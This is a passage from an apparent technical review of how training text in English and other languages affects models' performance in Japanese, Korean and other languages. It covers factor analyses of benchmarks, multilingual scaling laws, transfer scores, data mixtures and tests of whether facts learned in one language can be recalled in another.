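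Because strong models tend to be strong everywhere, the study went beyond comparing rankings. For each native test, it first predicted the score from the model's size and its reading comprehension in that language, then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much the prediction improved. On Skolprov, which consists of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, the translated score explained another 12.8% of the variation. It gave a robust improvement on three other tests, a fragile one on two, and no significant improvement on SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. The broad pattern held after also controlling for each model's English MMLU score.

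Scores on translated tests help predict scores on native exams, so Saito and colleagues' academic result is probably not just an artefact of translation. SwedishFacts looks like a Swedish counterpart to NIILC, but Thellmann and colleagues warn that it is also their only test without answer options, so its format might explain its result. Format is a less likely explanation in the Japanese study, because TriviaQA also has no answer options but its scores depend almost entirely on the general factor. Translated scores can also help predict results on tests with local content, as they did for a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz that is largely about Norwegian culture and current affairs.

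### A high correlation can hide a large gain

Even a correlation of 0.91 between MMLU and JMMLU leaves room for Japanese text to help a great deal. Suppose models' MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and that, without Japanese training, every model would get the same score on both tests. Now suppose that half the models, strong and weak alike, have had Japanese training that adds ten points to their JMMLU score. That training adds a standard deviation of 5 points, so the correlation becomes

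r = 12 / √(12² + 5²) = 12/13 ≈ 0.92.

In this example, training on Japanese text raises a model's score by ten points, yet the correlation is about as high as the real one. The correlation is high because the models differ so much in general ability, and it is weak evidence of how Japanese text would affect any one of them.

In Saito and colleagues' study, smaller models with continued pretraining in Japanese tended to beat the smaller English models on every Japanese test except arithmetic and code. Saito and colleagues also surveyed 15 earlier studies of models for other languages. Of those that tested common sense, eight reported gains from target-language training and one reported no change. Of the five that tested academic subjects, three reported gains and two reported gains only in some cases. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that these findings contrast with their own conclusion.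 The evidence is probably too weak to say that Japanese text is unnecessary for common sense and academic subjects, but it is reasonably good for arithmetic and code.

### Developers chose the data

Developers did not choose at random which models to train on Japanese text. Those models came mostly from Japanese developers, who may also have picked better Japanese sources or used tokenizers that suit the language. These choices, as well as the budget, could raise the Japanese factor. Saito and colleagues respond that the models were trained with many different recipes, and a finding that holds across them is less likely to come from any one recipe.

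The 35 models are less varied than they might seem. Of the 27 used to calculate the correlation with the English budget, 16 are Llama 2, Llama 3 or models derived from them. The rerun on models trained from scratch excludes derived models, but it leaves only ten models for the Japanese budget, five Japanese and five from the Llama series. With ten models, a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. The Japanese token counts for the Llama models are also guesses, because the team assumed that 0.1% of their training text was Japanese. Still, the Japanese models were trained on so much more Japanese text that a moderately wrong guess would hardly change the result.

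The general factor is also less stable than the Japanese one. PCA has no separate term for effects specific to a single test, such as those of an odd answer format, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. Saito and colleagues therefore tried a method that has one, with Promax rotation, which lets factors correlate and tries to tie each test to only a few of them. The Japanese factor and the arithmetic-and-code factor appeared again, but the general factor was replaced by one that loaded mainly on English tests, which the team interprets as English ability.

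A general factor is to be expected. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first principal component explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five English benchmarks. The link between the Japanese factor and a particular kind of text is more distinctive. On an English leaderboard, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that only the largest component grew clearly with computing power, while the next two stayed almost flat.

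### Korean evidence

Nobody seems to have published a comparable factor analysis for Korean by late 2026. The closest work is *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024), which reports correlations between models' scores on the five Korean tests in a public ranking. Scores on its Korean versions of three English tests (science questions, sentence completion and MMLU) rose and fell together. Scores on a truthfulness test correlated much less with these, and scores on a newer common-sense test fell in between. None of the five tests focused on knowledge of Korea, so they were unlikely to reveal a Korean counterpart to the Japanese factor. The correlations also changed considerably with model size, so any one set of factors may not be permanent.

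Two other Korean studies fit parts of the Japanese pattern. Models ranked differently on Ko and colleagues' questions about Korean culture than on the English test of the same type, as one would expect if local knowledge is a separate factor. Performance on Korean grammar seems to depend more on general ability. *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) found that three 32-billion-parameter models it classed as English-centric matched or beat every Korean-centric model on Korean grammar. The paper attributes this to the three models' training on more than 29 languages, and to many of the Korean models being small or old. "English-centric" is therefore a loose label, and the comparison can't show how much Korean text the three models had seen.

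### Comparing languages instead of models

Another approach is to test whether the same model does better in languages with more training text. Developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so researchers usually substitute the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* gave models the same sentences to translate into 29 languages and found a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of this share and its translation score. Translations into German scored 0.88 and those into Fijian 0.29.

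*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models' grammar in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows average scores for the largest model in each of six families, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

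| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Grammar improves steeply with more data and then levels off. For base models, at least, the highest group scores only four points above the second-highest. If Korean behaves like other languages with plenty of web text, basic grammar is unlikely to be what limits a large model. But the test provides little direct evidence about Korean, because it covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and Korean verbs don't change with the subject's number, person or gender.

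Post-training made models' grammar worse in every group of languages. The drop appears smallest in the languages with the least text because models had little knowledge above chance to lose there. When Chen and Jumelet compared sentence pairs on which the base model had been equally confident, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the group with the least text as in the group with the most. A language's share of pretraining text therefore doesn't fully determine a model's grammar, since two models with the same pretraining can differ after post-training.

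Comparisons across languages can be confounded because languages with little text often appear in only a few tests. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that a simple average of published scores put Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages, because its only test was easy. When they modelled each score as the sum of language, task and model effects plus noise, Haitian Creole fell to 34th. They assume that a language lags by the same amount on every task, which the Japanese results make doubtful. They suggest adding a term for combinations of language and task once enough data exist.

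The amount of text is also hard to separate from similarity to other languages. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2025), a study of mostly older models, found that accuracy at telling word senses apart rose with a language's pretraining text on most datasets, but so did grammatical similarity between the languages. *DEPART* (2026) found that the best predictor of a language's score was how closely a model's internal representation of it resembled that of English, while the language's resource class added little. This needn't contradict the other studies. More text may bring the representations closer together, and the amount of text would then explain little more in a statistical model that already includes their similarity.

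Zhang and colleagues compared about 80 models in 13 languages, including Korean, and separated two effects that a single score would combine. On questions without local content, models did better in English than in the local language, and this gap was smaller for languages with more resources (a correlation of 0.84). The extra benefit of asking about local facts in the local language showed no such trend (a correlation of −0.30). This benefit was larger for Chinese, Arabic and French in models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France, so it may depend more on which texts a developer collects than on how much text a language has.

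None of these studies controlled the amount of training text. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) varied the proportions of English, Dutch and Chinese in the pretraining text of small models. For each language, its share of the text explained about half of the variation in scores on that language. After further training on the test tasks, that share explained 37% for English and Dutch and only 14% for Chinese.

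## Pretraining experiments on language mixtures

Saito and colleagues could not separate the effect of English text from that of total text, because the released models varied too little. Researchers who train their own models can choose the text, so they can train two models that differ only in their training text. Any difference in the results then comes from the text, apart from small random variation between training runs.

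Experiments that fix the total training budget replace some target-language text with English, so their results combine any gain from English with the loss from having less target-language text. Adding English to a fixed amount of target-language text isolates transfer, but the models with English then take more compute to train.

This control limits model size, because training hundreds of models as large as Llama-2-70B for an experiment is too expensive. The models here have at most about 8 billion parameters, and many of the main results come from models with 1 to 3 billion.

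### A loss law that counts other languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) covers 774 training runs, more than any earlier public study of multilingual training. The models had 10 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in over 400 languages. Some runs used one language, some used two in equal parts, and others used mixtures of up to 420. The team measured loss on unseen text in 48 languages, using a version of loss that depends less on how the tokenizer splits each language.

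They summarise the runs in a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D_eff shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fit to the training runs.

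Most scaling laws put the plain number of training tokens where this one has D_eff, the effective amount of data for the target language:

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ₁·S(D₁) + τ₂·S(D₂) + τ₃·S(D₃) + τ_other·S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, D₁ to D₃ are the token counts for the three languages most often mixed with it in the experiments, and D_other covers everything else. Each τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token from another source counts as. For example, if a model is trained on 10 billion Korean tokens and 100 billion English ones, and τ for English is 0.05, the English counts as 5 billion extra Korean tokens and D_eff is 15 billion.

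S discounts repetition. U is the number of different tokens available in a language, and S(D) equals D until the model has read all of them once. After that,

S(D) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ],

where λ sets how fast rereading loses its value. If λ were 1, reading 10 billion tokens twice would count as 16.3 billion, and no amount of rereading would count as more than 20 billion. This matters a good deal outside English. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so a model that trained on 42 billion tokens of Swahili would read the same pages more than fifty times.

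To test whether the extra terms improve the law's predictions, Longpre and colleagues fitted versions of the law to some multilingual runs and used them to predict the loss of the others. R² is the share of the variation in loss that the law predicts, and it is negative when the law does worse than always guessing the average.

| What the law counts | Random sample of runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
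|---|---|---|---|
| Target-language tokens only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Also other languages, at one shared rate | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Also separate rates for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

So text in other languages affects how well a model predicts the target language, and the effect depends on which languages they are. The fit does not yet show whether the effect is large or beneficial.

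### The bilingual transfer score

For that, Longpre and colleagues trained pairs of models with 2 billion parameters each. One model in a pair reads only the target language, for 42 billion tokens, and reaches a certain loss. The other reads a half-and-half mixture of the target language and a source language until it reaches the same loss in the target language. If the first model needs d_mono tokens and the second needs d_bi, the bilingual transfer score is

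(2 · d_mono − d_bi) / d_mono.

Suppose the bilingual model needs 70 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. The score is (84 − 70)/42 = +0.33. The 35 billion tokens of source text replace 7 billion of the 42 billion target-language tokens that the monolingual model needs, so each source token is worth about a fifth of a target token. If the bilingual model needs 100 billion tokens, the score is (84 − 100)/42 = −0.38. It then reads 50 billion tokens of the target language, 8 billion more than the monolingual model, so the source text hinders learning.

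| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Target-language part | Score | Worth of one source token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | +1.00 | 1 target token |
| 70 billion | 35 billion | +0.33 | 0.20 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 50 billion | −0.38 | −0.16 |

A value of zero means the source text contributed nothing to the target language. The model has still learned a second language, which took extra computing time but did not reduce target-language quality.

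### Which languages help which

English is among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Related languages tend to help each other. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a shorter account for developers, mentions Swedish and German as sources for Norwegian, and Indonesian for Malay. But help is often one-way. Across all pairs, how much language A helps B is almost unrelated to how much B helps A (r = −0.11).

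A language can rank in the top five with a negative score. The average score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. To match the results of training on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, a typical target language needed about 47 billion tokens of its own text when trained alongside a source language in the same script, and about 50 billion alongside one in a different script.

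In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 24 of the languages and found that English had the highest average score as a source, at −0.005, followed by Hebrew at −0.074. Adding 42 billion tokens of English to the same amount of target-language text therefore made almost no difference, on average, to a small model's performance in the target language.

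English probably helps a large model trained mostly on English, with little Korean, more than these scores suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that scores rise as models get larger and fall as training gets longer. Scores for language pairs that interfere with each other in small models move towards zero in larger ones. The English-dominant model is larger than those in the experiment and sees less target text, but the experiment doesn't measure how much more English helps it.

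Every Korean score in this matrix is a prediction, because Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models for only ten languages: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. They predicted the other scores from an experiment that needed less compute, in which they continued training a multilingual model on one language and measured the loss in the others. The predictions were good on pairs with known scores (R² = 0.85), but scores for unmeasured languages still warrant some suspicion. Hebrew's second place, for instance, rests on predictions, and there is no obvious reason why a Semitic language with its own script should help most of the world's languages. The file on the Mozilla Data Collective's *ATLAS Cross-Lingual Transfer Matrix* (2026) page lists the scores for each target language and its sources.

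The results for the measured pairs are not encouraging for Korean. No other major language uses Hangul or is closely related to Korean, so every likely source language falls into the group that averages −0.39. English should do better than that average, as it does elsewhere.

A study of fine-tuning (brief further training on a particular task) supports the same conclusion. *MET* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on moral reasoning in one of six languages at a time, then tested it in all six. Its Korean score rose by 9.8 points after training in Korean, 2.1 after training in Hindi and 0.8 after training in Chinese. The paper attributes the large gain from Korean to the language's isolation, including its script and system of honorifics. It is equally plausible that moral reasoning in Korean depends on Korean social norms, in which case the gain would reflect local knowledge.

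### Why English comes first

Every source language in the experiment supplies the same number of tokens, so English can't lead simply because the models were trained on more of it. But the larger supply of English text could still help indirectly. The collection has 2.8 trillion English tokens, so the English half of a mixture never repeats, while a Hindi half would use each of the 7.9 billion Hindi tokens about five times. English pages also cover more subjects.

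Harmsen and colleagues tried to remove such advantages. They used a regression to estimate how much of each score came from the number of Wikipedia articles in the two languages, a difference in script, and the languages' distance in ancestry and geography, and then subtracted that amount. English lost first place to Marathi and Filipino, and Marathi's adjusted score was 0.24 higher than English's. The top language changed when they reran the analysis, but English consistently stayed out of first place.

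This is decent evidence that English leads because of its text rather than its grammar. It isn't a reason to train on Marathi, because the adjustment removes the advantage developers want from English, its huge supply of varied text, and the adjusted scores don't correspond to any trained model. The data are also rough, since the team read the scores off a published chart to one decimal place. The 24 languages don't include Spanish or German.

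They also tested whether grammar alone could predict the scores, using databases of features such as word order and case endings. For a language the method had not seen, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.62 for a method that used only script, family, region and the size of a language's Wikipedia. With 24 languages, this difference could be due to chance. The correlation fell to 0.41 when neither language of a pair was in the data, so developers can use grammar-based predictions for little more than shortlisting candidates.

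### Changing the script

Languages that share a script are often related or have borrowed words from each other, so the difference between −0.23 and −0.39 may not be due to script. Harmsen and colleagues found that script alone barely predicted individual scores (correlation 0.14), even though pairs with the same script did better on average.

A better test keeps the languages and changes the writing. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained models from scratch on eight languages in four pairs. Hindi and Urdu, for example, are close enough for speakers to understand each other but use different scripts, so a tokenizer sees hardly any common pieces in them. Each model read the same 21.7 billion words in one of three forms: the original scripts, the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which spells words by sound, or romanized text in Latin letters.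 Average scores for the smallest models, after fine-tuning on each task:

| Form of the text | Does one sentence follow from another? | What does the user want? |
|---|---|---|
| Original scripts | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| IPA | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| Romanized | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Original scripts in pretraining, romanized in fine-tuning | 63.5 | 45.3 |

Pretraining on romanized text did best at every model size, and its advantage over pretraining on the original scripts grew with size. Switching to Latin letters only at the end was harmful, so a developer can't easily give an existing model this benefit.

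Romanization raised the English score on the sentence task from 75.9 to 79.0, although it leaves English text unchanged, so some of the gain doesn't come from making related languages look more alike. The likely reason is the tokenizer. Its 100,000 tokens have only one alphabet to cover, so the same words take 33 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. The English score may have risen because the vocabulary was better or because the model learned the other seven languages more easily, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

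Korean was not one of the eight languages. Romanization would bring Korean's many English loanwords closer to the English words, as with *keompyuteo* and "computer", but the spellings still differ enough that the gain could be small.

### Varying the English share

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) used 30 languages and varied the share of English from 0 to 100 percent. They did this under both kinds of budget, with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters.

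In the runs with a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages hardly changed until English made up about 40% of the text, and rose once English reached about half. At 40% English, the other languages had 40 billion fewer tokens without visible harm, so English probably made up for some of the missing data. Diminishing returns from more data in any language may also be part of the explanation.

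In the other set of runs, the non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens and English was added to it. At an English share of 60%, the extra 135 billion tokens brought the total to 225 billion, two and a half times the original amount. Loss in the other languages stayed about the same. Foroutan and colleagues stress that English did no harm, contrary to the common worry about interference. For the question of where Korean gains come from, it is just as important that the added English did little to improve prediction of the non-English text.

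This agrees well with the near-zero average for English in *ATLAS*, which came from a different team and used different text and a different way of measuring. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that English neither helps nor hurts prediction much in small models with a reasonable amount of target-language text.

Foroutan and colleagues also found that English scores on standard benchmarks rose with the English share, while average scores in the other languages hardly changed under either budget, even in runs where loss had worsened. Models this small have little general capability to transfer to another language, so these flat scores are weak evidence about models a hundred times their size.

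They next tested whether a related language is a better source of transfer than English. They trained models on nine mostly Slavic languages, with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian did equally well when the main language's share was 50% or less, and Russian was slightly better from 60%. Using both gave the lowest loss. They suggest that English offers breadth, while Russian offers similarity to the smaller languages, which matters more when those languages have very little text. Korean has no closely related language to play the role of Russian.

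The order in which languages were introduced made no lasting difference. Some models were trained only on English for the first quarter of the run, others began with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and others mixed all the languages from the start. All reached the same final loss in the remaining languages. Models that began with English ended up better at it, but only because they had trained on more English text.

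### The cost of adding languages

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues put the number of languages, K, into the loss law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D_t^β

L∞ corresponds to the earlier E, and D_t is again the text for one language. A positive φ means that a model trained on more languages must be larger. A negative ψ means that each language needs less text when there are more languages, because the others help. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects are present but mild.

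Longpre and Ebrahimi explain that doubling the number of languages without losing quality in any of them takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total, or 83% as much text per language. Computing grows with the product, 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96. Training two separate models of the original size, each for half of the languages, would take 2 times the original computing, so joint training saves only about 2%. The saving in text is much larger, and it matters most for languages that have run out of text.

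The law assumes that every language gets an equal share, but commercial models are trained on very unequal shares. Foroutan and colleagues tested a mixture closer to common practice, keeping English at 40% of a 100-billion-token budget while raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got more than their natural share, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. That is a small increase for 375 added languages, but it applies only to English, whose share never changed. Performance in a mid-sized language like Korean could suffer more if the added languages reduced its share of the tokens.

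### Adapting a model or starting afresh

A developer who wants a good model for one language can train it from scratch or continue training a multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches with 2-billion-parameter models. The multilingual model they started from had been trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages. English made up 5% of the tokens and Korean made up 1.42%, the same share as most other large languages.

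The adapted model led at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues leave open why this point differs between languages. The adapted model plausibly fell behind because its parameters were already arranged to serve 420 languages, which helps when there is little new text but becomes a hindrance when there is enough of it.

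Many languages have too little text to reach that point. After filtering, MADLAD-400 contains 125 billion tokens of Chinese and about 8 billion of Hindi. Larger models need even more text. By the team's fit, the number of tokens at the crossover grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.65, so a model with 12.8 billion parameters would need 3.3 times as many, or very roughly 480 to 950 billion. The largest Polyglot-Ko is that size and was trained on less than half as much Korean text. If the rule holds for Korean, its developers would have got a better Korean model by starting from a multilingual one, as most Korean developers without a very large budget now do. The rule comes from one starting mixture, and the crossover would move if the starting model had been trained on more Korean.

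### Leakage

All of these experiments assume that the excluded language is absent from the training data, but web collections are not that clean. The software developers use to sort pages by language makes mistakes, and many pages mix languages, such as an English fan site that includes a Korean song title.

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that text collections sold as English contained other languages. Even a share under 1% came to hundreds of millions of tokens in a large collection, and models trained on this text did better in a language the more of it the text contained. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster studied PaLM, a large Google model that could translate without having been deliberately taught to. They found over 30 million pairs of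 translated passages in its training text, across at least 44 languages. Smaller models they trained without the bilingual text translated noticeably worse, though the difference shrank as the models grew.

When English leaks into a target-language collection, the transfer score understates what English contributes, because models probably learn the most from the first tokens of a language. If 1% of a "Japanese" collection is English, a "Japanese-only" model trained on 42 billion tokens has seen 420 million tokens of English. The score then compares a model that has seen some English with one that has seen a lot. Similarly, if Korean leaked into an English collection at the 0.06% rate that Son and colleagues give for Llama-2, 100 billion "English-only" tokens would include 60 million Korean ones.

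*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that were each trained on up to 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English collections. When two of these models processed the same sentence in their own languages, their internal activations were still similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.78 for translated sentence pairs and 0.17 for pairs that weren't translations, and it increased with the amount of training text.

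Leakage is probably not the only reason languages share structure in a model. Languages describe the same world, and models trained on two different languages develop similar internal structure. But if up to 0.1% of a 1,000-megabyte corpus is English, that is still up to a megabyte, about as much text as two novels. Similar structure also isn't enough for a model trained only on German to answer a question in Korean, because it would need some Korean training data.

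### Loss is not accuracy on a Korean exam

*ATLAS* measures loss throughout, but models with similar loss can have different test scores. Foroutan and colleagues trained two of their 3-billion-parameter models on the same amount of English text but divided the rest of the training data differently among 25 other languages. The models had almost the same English loss, 2.678 and 2.675, but the first scored 50.1% on English benchmarks and the second 43.2%.

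This is less surprising for a Korean licence exam because loss is averaged over many tokens. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token page of housing law is the minimum distance between a building and a road. If one model gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses on that token differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, which adds only about 0.002 to the gap in average loss over the page. That is less than a tenth of the rise in English loss when Foroutan and colleagues went from 25 languages to 400, yet the first model would probably get an exam question about that distance right and the second would probably get it wrong.

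Loss can also miss gains in reasoning. If English text teaches a model algebra, its loss on Korean web pages will barely change, because few contain any algebra, but its score on a Korean engineering exam may rise by several points. A transfer score near zero is therefore compatible with Llama-2-70B, trained on 1.2 billion Korean tokens, beating Polyglot-Ko on KMMLU. Loss on ordinary text mostly tracks language proficiency, and the experiments suggest that a small model needs text in the language itself to gain that proficiency.

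## Whether facts learned in one language can be recalled in another

Loss-based transfer scores don't show whether individual facts transfer between languages. Testing this means asking a model in Korean about a fact that appeared only in its English training text, but nobody can tell which real facts meet that condition. If a model answers in Korean that Einstein died in Princeton, the fact may have transferred from English, or the model may have been trained on a Korean biography of him. Searching the training text wouldn't resolve this, even for the few models whose developers publish it, because a page can word the fact in many ways, split it between two sentences, or call Einstein "the physicist".

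Researchers avoid this problem by choosing facts that probably appear in only one language, inventing facts, or deleting real facts from the training text.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used Wikipedia as a rough guide to which languages cover a fact. They looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, including Korean, and had at least 100 views in 2023. Of the 12 Wikipedias, for example, only the German one had an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Google's Gemini wrote a question from the opening of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and checked the translations into the other languages. The final dataset has 384 questions, 33 of them from Korean articles, each in 12 languages.

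A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in both the source language, where the article exists, and the language being tested. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models, did so for 41.6% of questions. Of the questions it answered correctly in the source language, it also answered 65.0% correctly in the tested language, so it knew about 64% of the facts in the source language (41.6 / 65.0). The scores seem to count the source language as one of the 12 tested, where transfer is perfect by definition. Without it, the 65% would be about 62%. The smaller open models transferred between 17% and 40% of the facts they knew in the source language.

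Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Added to the question | Correct in both languages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| A hint to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% |
| The title of the Wikipedia article, in the source language | 47.4% |
| The relevant text, in the source language | 94.3% |

The model could easily answer a Korean question about a German passage, but it had difficulty recalling the fact from memory. Its score rose 13 points when it was given the article's title, which suggests that it had learned some facts it couldn't recall from the translated question alone.

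*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of Wikipedia pages about the same subject, one in English and one in another language, where only the non-English page contained the answer. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well whichever language the question was in, while three open 8-billion-parameter models did 12 to 18 points worse when asked in English. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore avoid much of the difficulty of recalling facts across languages, if its search finds pages in the right language. When the two pages contradicted each other, though, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

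ECLeKTic's weak point is its assumption that a fact is rare in a language if Wikipedia has no article on it in that language. A film fan may well have written about Meister in English, and a model trained on that text could answer without transferring the fact from another language. Such cases would make the 65% too high, while awkward translations of obscure names would make it too low.

### Invented facts with known exposure

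Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed this uncertainty by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A model could learn these facts only from the text the team added to its training data. The team had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts mentioning each fact in each language, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies.

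Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 mentions in English and the same four options in Arabic. The facts in one group, for instance, appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. They scattered the mentions at random through pretraining text that was half English and half Arabic, and trained new models on it. The smaller models had 360 million parameters and were trained on 7.2 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion. Each model then answered five four-choice questions about every fact in each language.

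To measure how much a foreign mention is worth, they fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy in English = α + β_E · N_E + β_A · N_A + error

N_E and N_A are the numbers of times a fact appeared in English and in Arabic, and β_E and β_A are the accuracy gained from each English and each Arabic mention. The equivalence score is 100 × β_A / β_E. It is 100% if reading a fact in Arabic helps in English as much as reading it in English would, and 0% if the Arabic mentions don't help. Because the score is divided by β_E, a model doesn't score higher just for learning all facts faster.

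In one run, β_E was 0.00049 and β_A was 0.0000031. By the formula, 1,000 English mentions raise accuracy on English questions by 49 percentage points, and 1,000 Arabic mentions raise it by 0.3. β_A was 0.64% of β_E, so 1,000 Arabic mentions had about the same effect as six English ones.

Averaged over both directions, the score for English and Arabic was 0.9% at 360 million parameters and 5.9% at 7 billion. The score for English and Russian was 1.9% at the smaller size. A second set of facts, about invented people with common names, gave 1.3% for English and Arabic, so the unusual names in the first set did not cause the low scores.

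The differences between these scores don't mean much. The 95% interval around the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run. Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting gaps of a few points, so the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% is weak evidence that larger models share more. However, all the scores are clearly far below 100%.

Training on Arabic text taught the same small model almost no facts that it could use in English, but it did make the model slightly better at English. The model's perplexity on English text (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) was 19.5, compared with 20.5 for a model trained on the English half alone.

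### Real facts in Persian and Japanese

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 500 real facts, such as where Einstein died. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to limit forgetting. For some versions, they first deleted material from the Persian text. The model then had to choose among five answers, and the wrong ones were plausible, such as other cities connected with the person.

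| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject of a fact | 32.4% |
| Without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without a similar amount of random text, facts kept | 47.2% |

Deleting random text did not lower the score, so the fall from 46.6% to 32.4% came from losing the sentences about the subjects. The model trained without those sentences still scored 6.4 points higher than the model trained on no Persian, while the model trained on the complete text scored 20.6 points higher. Roughly a third of the gain therefore remained, although some of that third may come from better guessing in Persian.

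This is a severe test, because deleting every mention of Einstein also keeps the model from seeing his name in Persian letters. Ordinary Persian text would name him often without saying where he died. The 40.0% result is closer to that situation, but Oji and colleagues argue that the remaining text still contained some facts spread across neighbouring sentences. The true figure for a model that knows a name in Persian but has read the fact only in English is probably between 32.4% and 40.0%. The researchers tried to test this directly by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that kept the name, but accuracy dropped to 28.0%, possibly because the replacements were repetitive.

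Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned the subject. With all Persian mentions deleted, the model scored near the floor on subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English. For subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, it correctly answered in Persian 51% of the questions it got right in English, versus 82% after training on the complete Persian text. Subjects rooted in Iranian or Persian culture had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for globally famous ones. The model answered 21% of the Persian-related questions correctly in English, which is about chance, so it had almost no knowledge to transfer. The same presumably holds for local Korean knowledge that English pages rarely mention.

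*Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat more sharing between languages in a 13-billion-parameter model that already handled both English and Japanese well. The researchers trained it further on biomedical research summaries in one language, then asked it about the findings in both languages. After training in English, its accuracy rose by 22.1 points on reworded English questions and 3.6 points on Japanese questions. After training in Japanese, the gains were 18.9 points in Japanese and 3.1 in English.

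About a sixth of the gain from training in English or Japanese carried over to the other language. This fraction is rough because the English and Japanese questions weren't translations of each other. The cross-language gains are also net figures, since training in one language made the model forget some answers in the other. Doubling the training text with medical translations added only about three points, and general web translations brought no improvement.

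Some of the transfer may have come through shared notation. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on English, its loss on Japanese documents decreased mainly for numbers, punctuation and the English terms that Japanese researchers use.

### Two copies of English

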